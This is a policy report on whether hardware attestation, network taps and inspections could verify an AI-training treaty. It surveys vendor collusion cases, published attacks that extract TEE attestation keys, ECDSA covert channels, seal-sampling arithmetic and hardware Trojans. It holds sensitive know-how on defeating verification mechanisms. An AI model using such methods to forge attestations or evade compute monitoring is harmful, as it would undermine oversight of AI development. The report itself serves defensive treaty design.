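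Cankaya and colleagues tested their gateway only in a Python simulation, where it handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. They note that other researchers have already scrubbed packet headers at that speed with programmable switches, and they expect a hardware demonstration to take a small team a few months. It is also uncertain whether the fastest links inside a data centre will still work reliably after a splitter diverts part of their light, and Amodo is studying this.

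A simpler device, which limits the connections between small groups of chips, is further along. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so the device could permit inference and block large-scale training. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI accelerators in which such limits separated training from inference, and says that Amodo has built a 2026 prototype that applies the limit to each tray of chips. The device would help enforce the promise not to train in the declared data centre, but it would not show which model was running. For taps, *Fides* offers an open-source software testbed that hashes packets.

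The evidence is weakest for the system as a whole. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a status report by Amodo, which found significant progress on the algorithms but rated the security of the replay computers, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track". Attack testing of the replay method had not started. Lucid Computing wants to install a complete system in a working data centre and pay a skilled team to try to break it, within 18 months.

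## Would a vendor or its government misuse the keys, and would it be noticed?

Until a complete replay system has withstood serious attacks, a treaty would probably still rely partly on the vendors' attestations. The main reason to trust those attestations is that a vendor has a reputation to lose. That protects a verifier only if the vendor could refuse its own government, if somebody would probably discover that the keys had been misused, and if discovery would harm the vendor more than refusing.

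### Whether a vendor could refuse

The most encouraging precedent is Apple's public fight against an American court order in February 2016. The order required Apple to write and sign firmware that would let the FBI keep guessing the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI dropped the case the next month, after someone else had got into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel such a signature.

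In 2013, the FBI wanted data on one user of Lavabit, a small email company, and a court ordered the company to hand over the private key that protected every user's connection. The court also forbade the owner, Ladar Levison, to talk about the order. Levison first supplied the key on paper in tiny type, and the court fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy, after which he closed the company.

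Both cases went through the courts. An intelligence agency could instead ask quietly, offer money or recruit an employee. A large chip maker also has reasons to stay on good terms with the US government, which controls what the company may sell to China. Chinese vendors are probably even less able to refuse their government, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.

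### Crypto AG and Dual EC

In the best-documented case of collusion, intelligence agencies owned the vendor, so it had no reason to refuse them. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed, from an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West Germany's BND had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

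Iran came close to the truth in 1992, when it arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, but Bühler knew nothing about the owners. Several governments cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran was soon buying again. The Soviet Union and China never became customers because they were suspicious of the company's ties to the West. Switzerland's neutrality had reassured many of the countries that did buy, so moving a treaty's root of trust to a neutral country would be a weak safeguard by itself.

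In the second case, the government didn't own the vendor, and the vendor may not have known that its product was weakened. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual EC, which came from the National Security Agency (NSA). Anyone who knew a secret relation between the generator's two fixed constants could predict its output, and therefore the encryption keys that other programs made from it. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. The American security company RSA nevertheless kept Dual EC as the default in one of its products until 2013, when newspapers reported from Edward Snowden's documents that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid RSA $10 million to make the generator the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its product.

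Juniper Networks used the same generator in its firewalls, but with its own constant. In 2012 intruders replaced that constant with one that would let them decrypt the firewalls' traffic, so a weakness that one state had apparently designed for itself became useful to somebody else. Juniper did not announce its discovery of the change until December 2015.

Public proof took almost 50 years for Crypto AG, about six for Dual EC after the first warning, and three for Juniper. By comparison, a forbidden training run might take a few months. We can't tell from these cases how often such things happen, because they are only the ones that came to light.

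### Why a false certificate looks genuine

A chip's certificate is a short file that contains a public key, an identifier and the vendor's signature. The verifier checks the signature with the vendor's public key, which shows whether somebody signed the certificate with the matching private key. This check doesn't show who used the private key, or whether the chip described in the certificate exists.

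The other checks don't help, because whoever fakes a chip also holds its key and can put anything in its reports. The certificate would not be on the revocation list either, because a vendor that took part in the forgery would have no reason to revoke it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can be combined, acknowledges that nothing in the design of attestation prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations together. The two could add a fake TEE to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing, though this would not necessarily let them read what a genuine TEE was already processing.

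Websites have had the same problem. In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, created one for Google's sites. Browsers accepted it for weeks while somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The fraud was discovered because Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the keys to expect for Google's own sites, and the false key was not on it.

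### Logs, registers and spot checks

Google's engineers later designed public logs of website certificates, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without evidence of logging. Chips could have a similar log. The vendor would add each certificate to a hash tree, and the verifier would reject any attestation whose certificate was missing from it. Proving that one certificate is among 10 million takes about 24 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. The treaty parties would also have to compare the value at the top of the tree, so that the vendor couldn't show each of them a different log.

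With a log, the forger has to publish the false certificate, but an outsider still needs an independent count of the chips that left the factory to recognise it among millions of real ones. AMD's certificates change with the firmware, so the log would also have to link all of a chip's certificates to one identifier.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not appear to publish such a log. AMD's service returns a chip's certificate to anyone who knows the chip's identifier, and NVIDIA's service reports whether a particular certificate is still valid. Neither service gives outsiders a list of everything the company has certified.

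The parties could build a register of chips and their public keys without the vendors' help. Allen and colleagues cite recent work that ties an attestation to evidence that the host is a particular registered machine in a secured data centre. As with owner endorsements, inspectors would record the chips on arrival, but they would also store each chip's public key, so a false certificate would fail even if it used a listed identifier. They would disconnect the server from the network and send it a nonce over their own cable, because otherwise a computer elsewhere could answer in its place.

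Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not be secure against an adversary. They suggest identifying each chip by a private key or a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences, and expect this to take one to three years. Gloria Z thinks such circuits might remove the need to trust the vendor about where a key came from. They would make it harder for the vendor to keep copies of the chips' secrets, provided it never read them out in the factory. But the vendor could still certify a key that didn't come from any chip, so the register would still be necessary.

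A forger with a copy of a registered chip's secret key would pass checks against both the log and the register. Inspectors might catch this by switching off a randomly chosen server and requesting a report in its name. If a valid report arrives, somebody else has the key. The test works only if the forger doesn't know the server is off, but a prover standing next to the inspectors could warn the forger.

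Spot checks can also begin at the factory. Baker and colleagues propose verifying the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, mainly to find undeclared clusters. The factory checks would also supply the independent count that a log needs.

### What discovery would cost the vendor

The covert-adversary argument applies to the vendor as well as to the cheating state. If $p$ is the chance of discovery, $L$ the business the vendor would then lose, and $R$ the cost of refusing its government, the vendor has a financial reason to refuse only when

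$$p \times L > R.$$

If a forgery had a 2% chance of being discovered and discovery would cost the vendor $50 billion, the vendor's expected loss would be $1 billion. It would comply if its government credibly threatened it with a larger loss. A log and a register would raise the chance of discovery. They would also help a vendor that wants to refuse, because it could tell its government that the forgery would probably be discovered.

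The size of $L$ depends on whether customers can go elsewhere. DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month of its exposure because websites could easily buy certificates from its competitors. Juniper survived, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought it for about $14 billion in 2025. NVIDIA's customers have few alternatives, so its position is probably closer to Juniper's.

NVIDIA also has less revenue to lose in China than it once did. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026. A forgery aimed at China would therefore do NVIDIA serious financial harm only if customers in other countries also felt threatened.

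### Accusations and evidence since 2024

In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body, called for a security review of Intel's products. It accused Intel of selling chips with frequent flaws and of building in a backdoor through the Management Engine, a small separate processor that companies use to administer computers remotely. Its case rested partly on an undocumented setting, found by researchers in 2017, that turns off most of the Management Engine. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for a US government security programme. The association inferred that the US government was protecting its own computers from a backdoor it could use in everyone else's. The setting could also reflect ordinary caution about a complex component, and the association published no proof of a deliberate backdoor. Intel replied that it put product safety first and would talk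 to the authorities.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips and to claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. Outsiders could not confirm the denial, since they could not inspect the whole design.

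Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, argues that audits should be random, because a customer who knows the date can move the evidence first.

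The strictest option is a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the signer is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But the check would do little to expose an invented chip, because it locates the key, and a forger could install a small computer with a false or copied key at the declared site.

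Reports conflict on whether this is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* interview, reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Even if Foster is right, NVIDIA's ability to add a location check doesn't show that its chips already contain a hidden one.

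By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two related bills. One would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, and the other would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in early December that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed to put all three in the final package. Congress had not yet passed that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so enactment is likely.

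The US government may soon require a vendor to add a location check to the chips it exports. The requirement would be public, and a location check is not a way to forge attestations. But the requirement would make it harder for a Chinese official who already suspected the vendors to believe that they could refuse a secret request.

The US and Chinese governments already avoid each other's chips in sensitive places. Chinese procurement rules from December 2023 steer government offices away from Intel and AMD processors, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. From December 2027, a 2022 US law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers. These rules also serve industrial policy, so they are weak evidence that either side has found a backdoor.

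### What China would fear, and what the United States would fear

An American root of trust puts China at a disadvantage at sites in both countries. When China verifies an American data centre, the vendor that certifies the chips answers to the government under inspection. A false report would hide an American violation, and if the prover cooperated, the forger would not need access to the site. The argument that reputation deters misuse has to cover this case, but it is weakest here.

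When China is the prover, it has to worry about what the chips might reveal. Attestation itself offers a way out for data. AMD's chips sign their reports with a method called ECDSA, in which the chip picks a fresh random number $k$ for every signature. Anyone who knows the signing key $d$ can recover that number from the finished signature $(r, s)$ and the hash $h$ of the report:

$$k = s^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n,$$

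where $n$ is a fixed public number. A dishonest chip could use almost 48 bytes of encrypted data in place of the random number. The signature would still pass every check, but a verifier with a copy of the key could read the data. If the declared data centre's 1,250 servers each sent 20 reports a day, they could leak about 1.2 megabytes daily. At that rate a one-terabyte model would take more than 2,000 years, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single report. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described hidden channels of this kind in 1983, after working on ways to verify a missile treaty with the Soviet Union.

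Aarne and Petrie suggest that many worries about backdoors would ease if the side that designed a chip lacked the access needed to exploit them. China could keep the machines off the internet and pass their reports through its own equipment. That would stop most remote commands, but the signatures would still have to reach the verifier, and a chip could hide information in them unless the signature method left it no random choices.

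China would also have to consider forged evidence against itself. Someone with a Chinese server's signing key could forge a report that the server had loaded a forbidden program. Other countries could not tell this report from a real one, so a valid signature would no longer prove a violation to anyone who suspected the vendor.

The United States would have less reason to fear that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA would willingly forge reports for Beijing, but it still could not assume that the chain of trust was secure on Chinese soil. In 2023 a group that Washington linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that give users access to their email, and read messages at the State and Commerce departments. China denied involvement. A US review board found in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. The State Department had noticed the intrusion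 because it paid for detailed access logs and had written its own alert, which supports having someone other than the vendor monitor the logs.

American lawmakers also have doubts about a vendor's dealings with China. Eastland writes that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, whose company was under investigation for breaking export rules. The Korea Times reports that China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. The allegations are not evidence that anybody accessed a signing key. A Chinese prover would in any case possess the machines and could try to extract their keys directly.

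The American advantage may also shrink as China replaces American chips. An American verifier at a data centre full of Huawei processors would depend on a Chinese root of trust, just as a Chinese verifier in the United States would depend on an American one. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay about Cankaya's design, describes two sides that trust their own domestic chips but fear that the other's spy agency would tamper with a shared chip. If each country attested its data centres with its own chips, the prover would face less risk of hidden leaks, but every verifier would have to trust a vendor under the prover's control.

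## Do the keys hold when the inspected state owns the machines?

A prover with thousands of a vendor's chips in its own buildings can try to extract their keys, even if the vendor is loyal. In October 2025 one team of university researchers published a way to extract attestation keys from Intel's processors with cheap equipment, and by April 2026 another had recovered the root secret of an AMD processor with software alone.

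### Intel's keys for under $1,000

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, partly because they bought it second-hand, whereas an earlier paper had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used the device to recover an Intel server's provisioning certification key (PCK), which Intel certifies for each processor. Intel's service rated the server "UpToDate", so a verifier would have had no reason to reject it.

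With the PCK, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign quotes with any content. Intel could always have done this, but now the owner of a machine can do it without Intel's help. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says this takes about 15 minutes. It adds that a quote with nonsensical measurements still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

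The result for AMD was narrower. On a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest at the time, the team took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but did not take the chip's attestation key. AMD's reports could still be trusted to show which software had started. But if that software signs a treaty's log with its own key, a prover who stole the key could write false entries, and the attestation for the key would still be genuine.

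Chuang and colleagues defeated the attestation of NVIDIA's GPU without breaking the GPU itself. They combined a forged Intel quote with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, which let them pass both checks while running AI software with no protection.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the method outside the laboratory. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not promise to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the server platforms concerned. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update could not change how these processors encrypt memory, so the weakness will remain for as long as they are in use.

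### Why AMD's 2021 repair does not protect a verifier

The attack on AMD's Milan processors does not require attaching a device to the memory. Shen and Qin assume an attacker who controls the server's software and can replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, which an owner can do through the server's management tools. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand a hostile hypervisor, so the company cannot dismiss this result as a physical attack.

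The attack has two parts. The first gives the attacker control of the security processor, and the second recovers the root seed. Shen and Qin reported the first part to AMD on 6 January 2026 and the second on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that it saw no need for action, because the second part depends on the first, which uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls the first part a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it is not possible on modern firmware. The notice does not mention the root seed.

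This answer may satisfy a cloud customer whose provider keeps its firmware current, but it does not help a treaty verifier, because the prover can go back to the old firmware. The code that loads the firmware accepts old versions, and AMD cannot change that code because it is part of the chip. Rejecting the old firmware's signing keys does not solve the problem, because someone who has recovered the root seed can sign as the newest version.

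Shen and Qin claim this only for Milan. They recommend that AMD prevent changes to the relevant fuses in future hardware, which would not protect chips already sold. They also cite a 2021 physical attack that recovered the same kind of secret from AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors, which include Milan. The simplest course for a treaty would be to refuse attestations from Milan processors.

### Flaws that updates can repair, and one that they cannot

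Since 2025, researchers have found several other flaws in AMD's technology, including some that let a hostile hypervisor interfere with how the chip sets up its protections. AMD has fixed many such flaws with new firmware or microcode that has a higher version number, so a verifier can require the fixed version. AMD sometimes also fixes flaws that it considers outside its promises. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for one such flaw, released in November and December 2025 for processors from Milan to the current generation. On Milan, the fix left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a verifier that checked only that number could not tell whether the fix was installed.

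Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) acknowledges a paper claiming that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from confidential virtual machines, and says that careful programming of the software inside them can prevent this. A verifier that sent secret test questions to a prover's servers would have to worry that the prover could infer them.

Some newer processors have protections against attacks on memory, but none of them stops a device that only listens:

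| Protection | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's memory check at startup | Memory modules that misreport themselves | Devices that become active after startup |
| Intel's integrity mode, on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 | Devices that redirect the processor to the wrong memory | Devices that only listen, as in TEE.fail |
| AMD's ciphertext hiding, on Zen 5 | A hypervisor that studies encrypted memory | Anyone who can read the connection to the memory |

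The first two protections concern attacks such as Battering RAM, which a separate team published a month before TEE.fail. According to KU Leuven, that team's device cost less than 50 euros and extracted sensitive information from servers protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. It worked only with older DDR4 memory.

Programs can also disguise their own secrets in memory, though Chuang and colleagues expect this to be expensive. A treaty's inference software could protect its log key this way, but not the PCK, because only Intel can rewrite the enclave that uses the PCK.

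### The operator that the vendors expect customers to trust

Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's security model assumes the cloud company might attack through the hypervisor it operates, but won't use its physical access to the machines to attack the chips. This is reasonable in a commercial cloud, but under a treaty the host trusted not to attack the chips is the state being inspected.

Intel advises those who rely on attestations to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary attestation contains nothing about who hosts the machine, so a user cannot judge the risk of a physical attack. A treaty verifier would know that the host was the inspected state, and would therefore have more reason to worry about such an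 attack.

According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM assumes that the attackers are rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement, or people who could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. A state prover could call on all of them.

### The same choice in memory encryption

Intel and AMD both encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt the data can still see when a value repeats. With enough known values to compare, these repetitions can reveal a key.

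Intel once avoided this problem in the version of SGX for personal computers, which varied the encryption with every write but protected only 512 megabytes of memory. Servers needed up to a terabyte, so Intel stopped varying the encryption to protect that much. AMD made the same choice. A lasting repair requires a new encryption engine inside the processor, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

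The two vendors' failures are related but not identical. Eavesdropping on memory exposes Intel's attestation keys because Intel's enclaves handle them in main memory. On AMD servers, the same method has exposed only programs' secrets, because AMD's security processor signs the attestation reports itself. The Milan flaw comes from AMD's firmware and fuses and has no known equivalent at Intel. A verifier that demanded matching results from an Intel server and a recent AMD server would still gain some protection, because nobody has published a way to take the attestation keys of both.

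It would gain less than the usual arithmetic of independent failures suggests, because the prover has both machines and as much time as it likes. Suppose a state's laboratory has an 80% chance of breaking each design, and the two chances are fully independent. The chance that it breaks both is

$$0.8^2 = 0.64.$$

The second vendor removes only a fifth of the risk. When each design had a 10% chance of failing, it removed nine-tenths.

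### How far one stolen key goes

Defenders of attestation can reply that a stolen key is valid for only one chip. Intel's certificate ties the PCK to an identifier of the processor it came from, and Sakurai notes that this holds even after a theft. If inspectors have registered the processors in the declared data centre, a key from a server bought elsewhere will fail the check, so the prover would have to attack the registered machines.

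That would not take a state long. The declared data centre has 1,250 servers, and at 15 minutes each, one team could take all of their keys in

$$1{,}250 \times 0.25 \text{ hours} \approx 313 \text{ hours},$$

or 13 days of continuous work. Ten teams would need a little over a day, with equipment worth about $10,000. Opening and reassembling the servers would add to this, but the work would still be small compared with the value of a covert training run. The register is useful mainly because it forces the prover to open many machines at a known site, where inspectors could look for signs of it.

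The prover might also have extracted the keys before the inspectors arrived. On Intel's machines, the owner can partly remedy this by resetting the platform at installation, which clears information that could later help a forger. Inspectors could insist on watching the reset and sealing the server straight afterwards. On AMD's chips, the root seed is in the fuses and a reset cannot replace it, so a Milan processor remains permanently suspect if the prover has ever had unsupervised access to it.

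### Guards, cameras and seals

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how Google protects its data centres with armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. Only these measures prevent someone with a cheap device from extracting the attestation keys. According to the essay, they work fairly well, because an attacker must bring in equipment, attach it to a running system and retrieve the data, and several people would know about it. In a passage the essay quotes, Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing until 2025, calls it a mistake to try to remove the host from the circle of trust. She sees the technology's real use as making forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

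At a treaty site, the prover would employ the guards, and they would let attackers in. The verifier would need its own seals and cameras, and inspectors to check them. Small versions of these safeguards exist. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's measures include tamper-evident radio tags, and Rezabek and colleagues point to Apple, which combines certification of its servers with sensors that detect physical access.

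Seals work best against cheating on a large scale. Each false CPU report frees eight GPUs for other work, so a prover that wanted 1,000 GPUs would have to open 125 of the 1,250 servers. If inspectors examined 30 seals at random, their chance of finding at least one broken seal would be

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96.$$

For a project that needed only 96 GPUs, the prover would open 12 servers, and the same inspection would have about a 25% chance of catching it. Both figures assume that a seal always shows when someone has opened the case.

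Repairs complicate this, because they give technicians a legitimate reason to open servers. If 5% of the servers needed repair each year, someone would break a seal more than once a week. An inspector or a camera would have to monitor each repair, and someone would have to check every new memory module for a hidden device before it was installed.

A seal on the case does not reveal software attacks. The prover could replace a Milan server's firmware over the management network without touching the case. The prover could also use an attack called BadAML, in which the host puts harmful code in the configuration tables it passes to a confidential virtual machine. Inspectors would also need to control the management network, and the appraisal service would have to reject any configuration that left those tables unmeasured. Guarding the site does not help if the vendor has a copy of the keys.

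### What attestation adds to a guarded site

Attestation is still worth using when a verifier needs guards anyway, mainly because cameras and seals can show that nobody has opened a server, but not which program it is running. Attestation can identify the program on every server, as often as the verifier asks, without giving the guards access to the model's weights. The chips already have the feature, so using it adds little cost.

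Attestation also makes cheating harder to hide. On an unattested server, an administrator can replace the approved program with a few commands, and the guards will see nothing unusual. If the server is attested and its keys are still safe, the same change produces a measurement that doesn't match the approved program. To avoid that mismatch, the prover has to open sealed cases, which a technician might report, or find a new flaw, which a routine update might fix.

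The network taps and replay room in Cankaya's design also need guards, but they don't depend on the vendors' keys. Once the parties have paid for a guarded site, the taps can supply much of what attestation offers, and their evidence remains valid even if a key is stolen. Attestation is then most useful as a second, cheaper check on the same servers. A replay may show that a server's output did not come from the attested program, even though its attestation is valid. If the inspectors can rule out a technical fault, they then have good reason to suspect that somebody has stolen the server's key or altered its software after launch.

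## Can a chip be shown to contain no hidden functions?

Guards and seals can protect a chip from the prover, but they do nothing about a function that the designer or the factory hid inside it. A state that suspects one will want to examine the chip for itself. Supporters of jointly built processors hope rivals can examine a chip well enough to trust the same device. Cankaya doubts they can, and so leaves only optical parts for both sides to inspect. Gloria Z, who defends TEEs, thinks the biggest problem with using them in a treaty is that hardware is hard to audit. Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order".

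### Four things to check

A chip is free of hidden functions and secret copies of its key only if four claims are true:

- The design does what its makers say and nothing else.
- The factory built that design.
- The firmware on the chip is the firmware that inspectors reviewed.
- Nobody outside the chip has a copy of its secret key.

A chip's design, manufacture, firmware and key each need separate evidence. Inspectors can read every line of the design, but the factory can still build something different. Microscope images may reveal the difference, but they don't show which firmware the chip will load later. The chip can report a hash of its firmware, though an altered chip could report the expected hash regardless of what it was running. Even a chip with no hidden functions is of little use to the verifier if the factory machine that wrote its key kept a copy.

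Feeding the finished chip inputs and checking its outputs would be much easier, but this can miss a hidden circuit that waits for a trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that altered firmware can pass routine tests in the same way.

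Many chips also test themselves by compressing their responses to thousands of inputs into a short signature. Different responses sometimes give the same signature, and *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains how an attacker can choose an alteration that leaves the signature unchanged. Adding a circuit to detect alterations doesn't rule out hidden functions, because the factory can alter that circuit too.

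### Open designs and what stays closed

Engineers have made the most progress on the first claim, which is about the design. OpenTitan, a project that Google and the non-profit company lowRISC started in 2019, publishes the design and firmware of a small security chip. Gloria Z mentions Chromebooks, Google's laptops, as a commercial product that uses an open design of this kind. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together, is a block that a chip maker can put inside a larger processor to hold the processor's identity and record its firmware. So two of the three vendors whose keys a treaty would depend on have already helped write an open root of trust.

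Much of the hardware around these designs remains closed. A Chromebook's main processor is proprietary, and so are some manufacturer-supplied parts of the OpenTitan chip, such as its flash memory. In a server processor with Caliptra, the circuits that encrypt memory and keep virtual machines apart would still be the vendor's own. Those circuits could leak data or give Caliptra a false measurement, and Caliptra's signature on that measurement would still be valid.

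A published design can also contain a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake or an odd choice. Dual EC, the weakened random-number generator, was a public standard, yet companies kept using it for years after outsiders found the flaw.

Gloria Z is still optimistic, because components that distrustful parties share, such as encryption algorithms and operating-system kernels, tend to become public goods, and demand for audits may gradually open the other layers. A treaty could instead give inspectors confidential access to a vendor's designs and factories, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspectors.

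Petrie and Aarne suggest another way to make a design open, using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). These chips contain many similar blocks, which the owner connects by loading a configuration. The parties could publish the configuration, and the regular structure might make alterations easier to spot. They could also choose at random among many configurations that do the same job, so that a saboteur at the factory would not know which blocks would handle the key. The circuit that loads the configuration would still be the manufacturer's, and the parties would have to examine it like any other.

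### Comparing the silicon with its layout

To check whether the factory built the agreed design, a laboratory grinds the chip down from the back and photographs it with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compares the images, cell by cell, with the layout file that the designers sent to the factory. A cell is a ready-made group of transistors that performs a simple logical operation.

The main test of this method is a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, *Red team vs. blue team*. It used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which engineers name by a size in nanometres (nm). The red team altered the layout files instead of the chips, so that the real chips no longer matched, and the blue team looked for the differences. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the images with a method of their own.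 These are the results for the six swapped cells on each chip:

| Generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The newer method examines vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in the images, and tests whether another type of cell would fit the dots better than the type in the layout. It did badly at 65 nm because it wrongly counted bright specks in the images as vias.

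The perfect score on these 24 swaps provides limited reassurance because the red team had not picked the swaps that were hardest to see. Dorschel and colleagues therefore searched each manufacturer's library for cells that look the same but have different functions. They found five pairs with vias in identical places in the 28 nm library, one each in the 40 nm and 90 nm libraries, and none in the 65 nm library, although some pairs there came close. Most of the matching pairs had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. The researchers had already averaged up to 50 copies of each cell to remove noise, so they conclude that a better microscope would not solve the problem by itself.

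To show what an attacker could do with such a pair, they swapped two cells in the 28 nm layout of Ibex, a small open processor. The modified design gave every program the highest level of privilege. They did not manufacture the modified chip, and a user would notice the change as soon as an ordinary program succeeded in doing something forbidden. A Trojan (a hidden malicious circuit) that waited for a trigger would need many more swaps.

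Designers of new chips can leave out the lookalike cells, so that a swapped-in cell no longer resembles anything that should be there. At 28 nm this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. Those increases are negligible for a purpose-built treaty processor. This remedy doesn't help with chips that vendors have already made.

The study also assumes an attacker who can only swap one library cell for another, whereas a factory working for its government could change almost anything. Dorschel and colleagues have tested nothing smaller than 28 nm, which is an old generation, and they expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink.

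Size is a further obstacle, because larger chips take longer to image. NVIDIA's H100 covers 814 square millimetres. At 5 nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer would have about 33 trillion pixels, and a microscope that records 10 million pixels a second would need about 38 days to capture it. The pixel size and speed are only plausible assumptions. With the same assumptions, one layer of a 4-square-millimetre security chip would take less than five hours. This is a good argument for putting the trusted functions in a small separate chip, as Petrie and Aarne propose.

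### Changes that leave the layout intact

Chip makers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each region conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) proposed altering a chip by changing only the dopants in existing transistors. All the wiring stays as designed, so the chip passes optical inspection and matches an unaltered chip.

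One of their targets was a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The alteration let the attacker reduce the unpredictability of its output from 128 bits to any number they chose. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*, the altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and the statistical tests that NIST recommends.

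This kind of alteration could give away an attestation key. The ECDSA formula that lets a key holder recover the random number $k$ also works in reverse. Anyone who can guess $k$ can compute the signing key $d$ from the signature $(r, s)$ and the report's hash $h$:

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n.$$

If the weakened generator left only 32 bits of uncertainty, $k$ would have about 4 billion possible values. An ordinary computer could try them all and recover the key from a single report.

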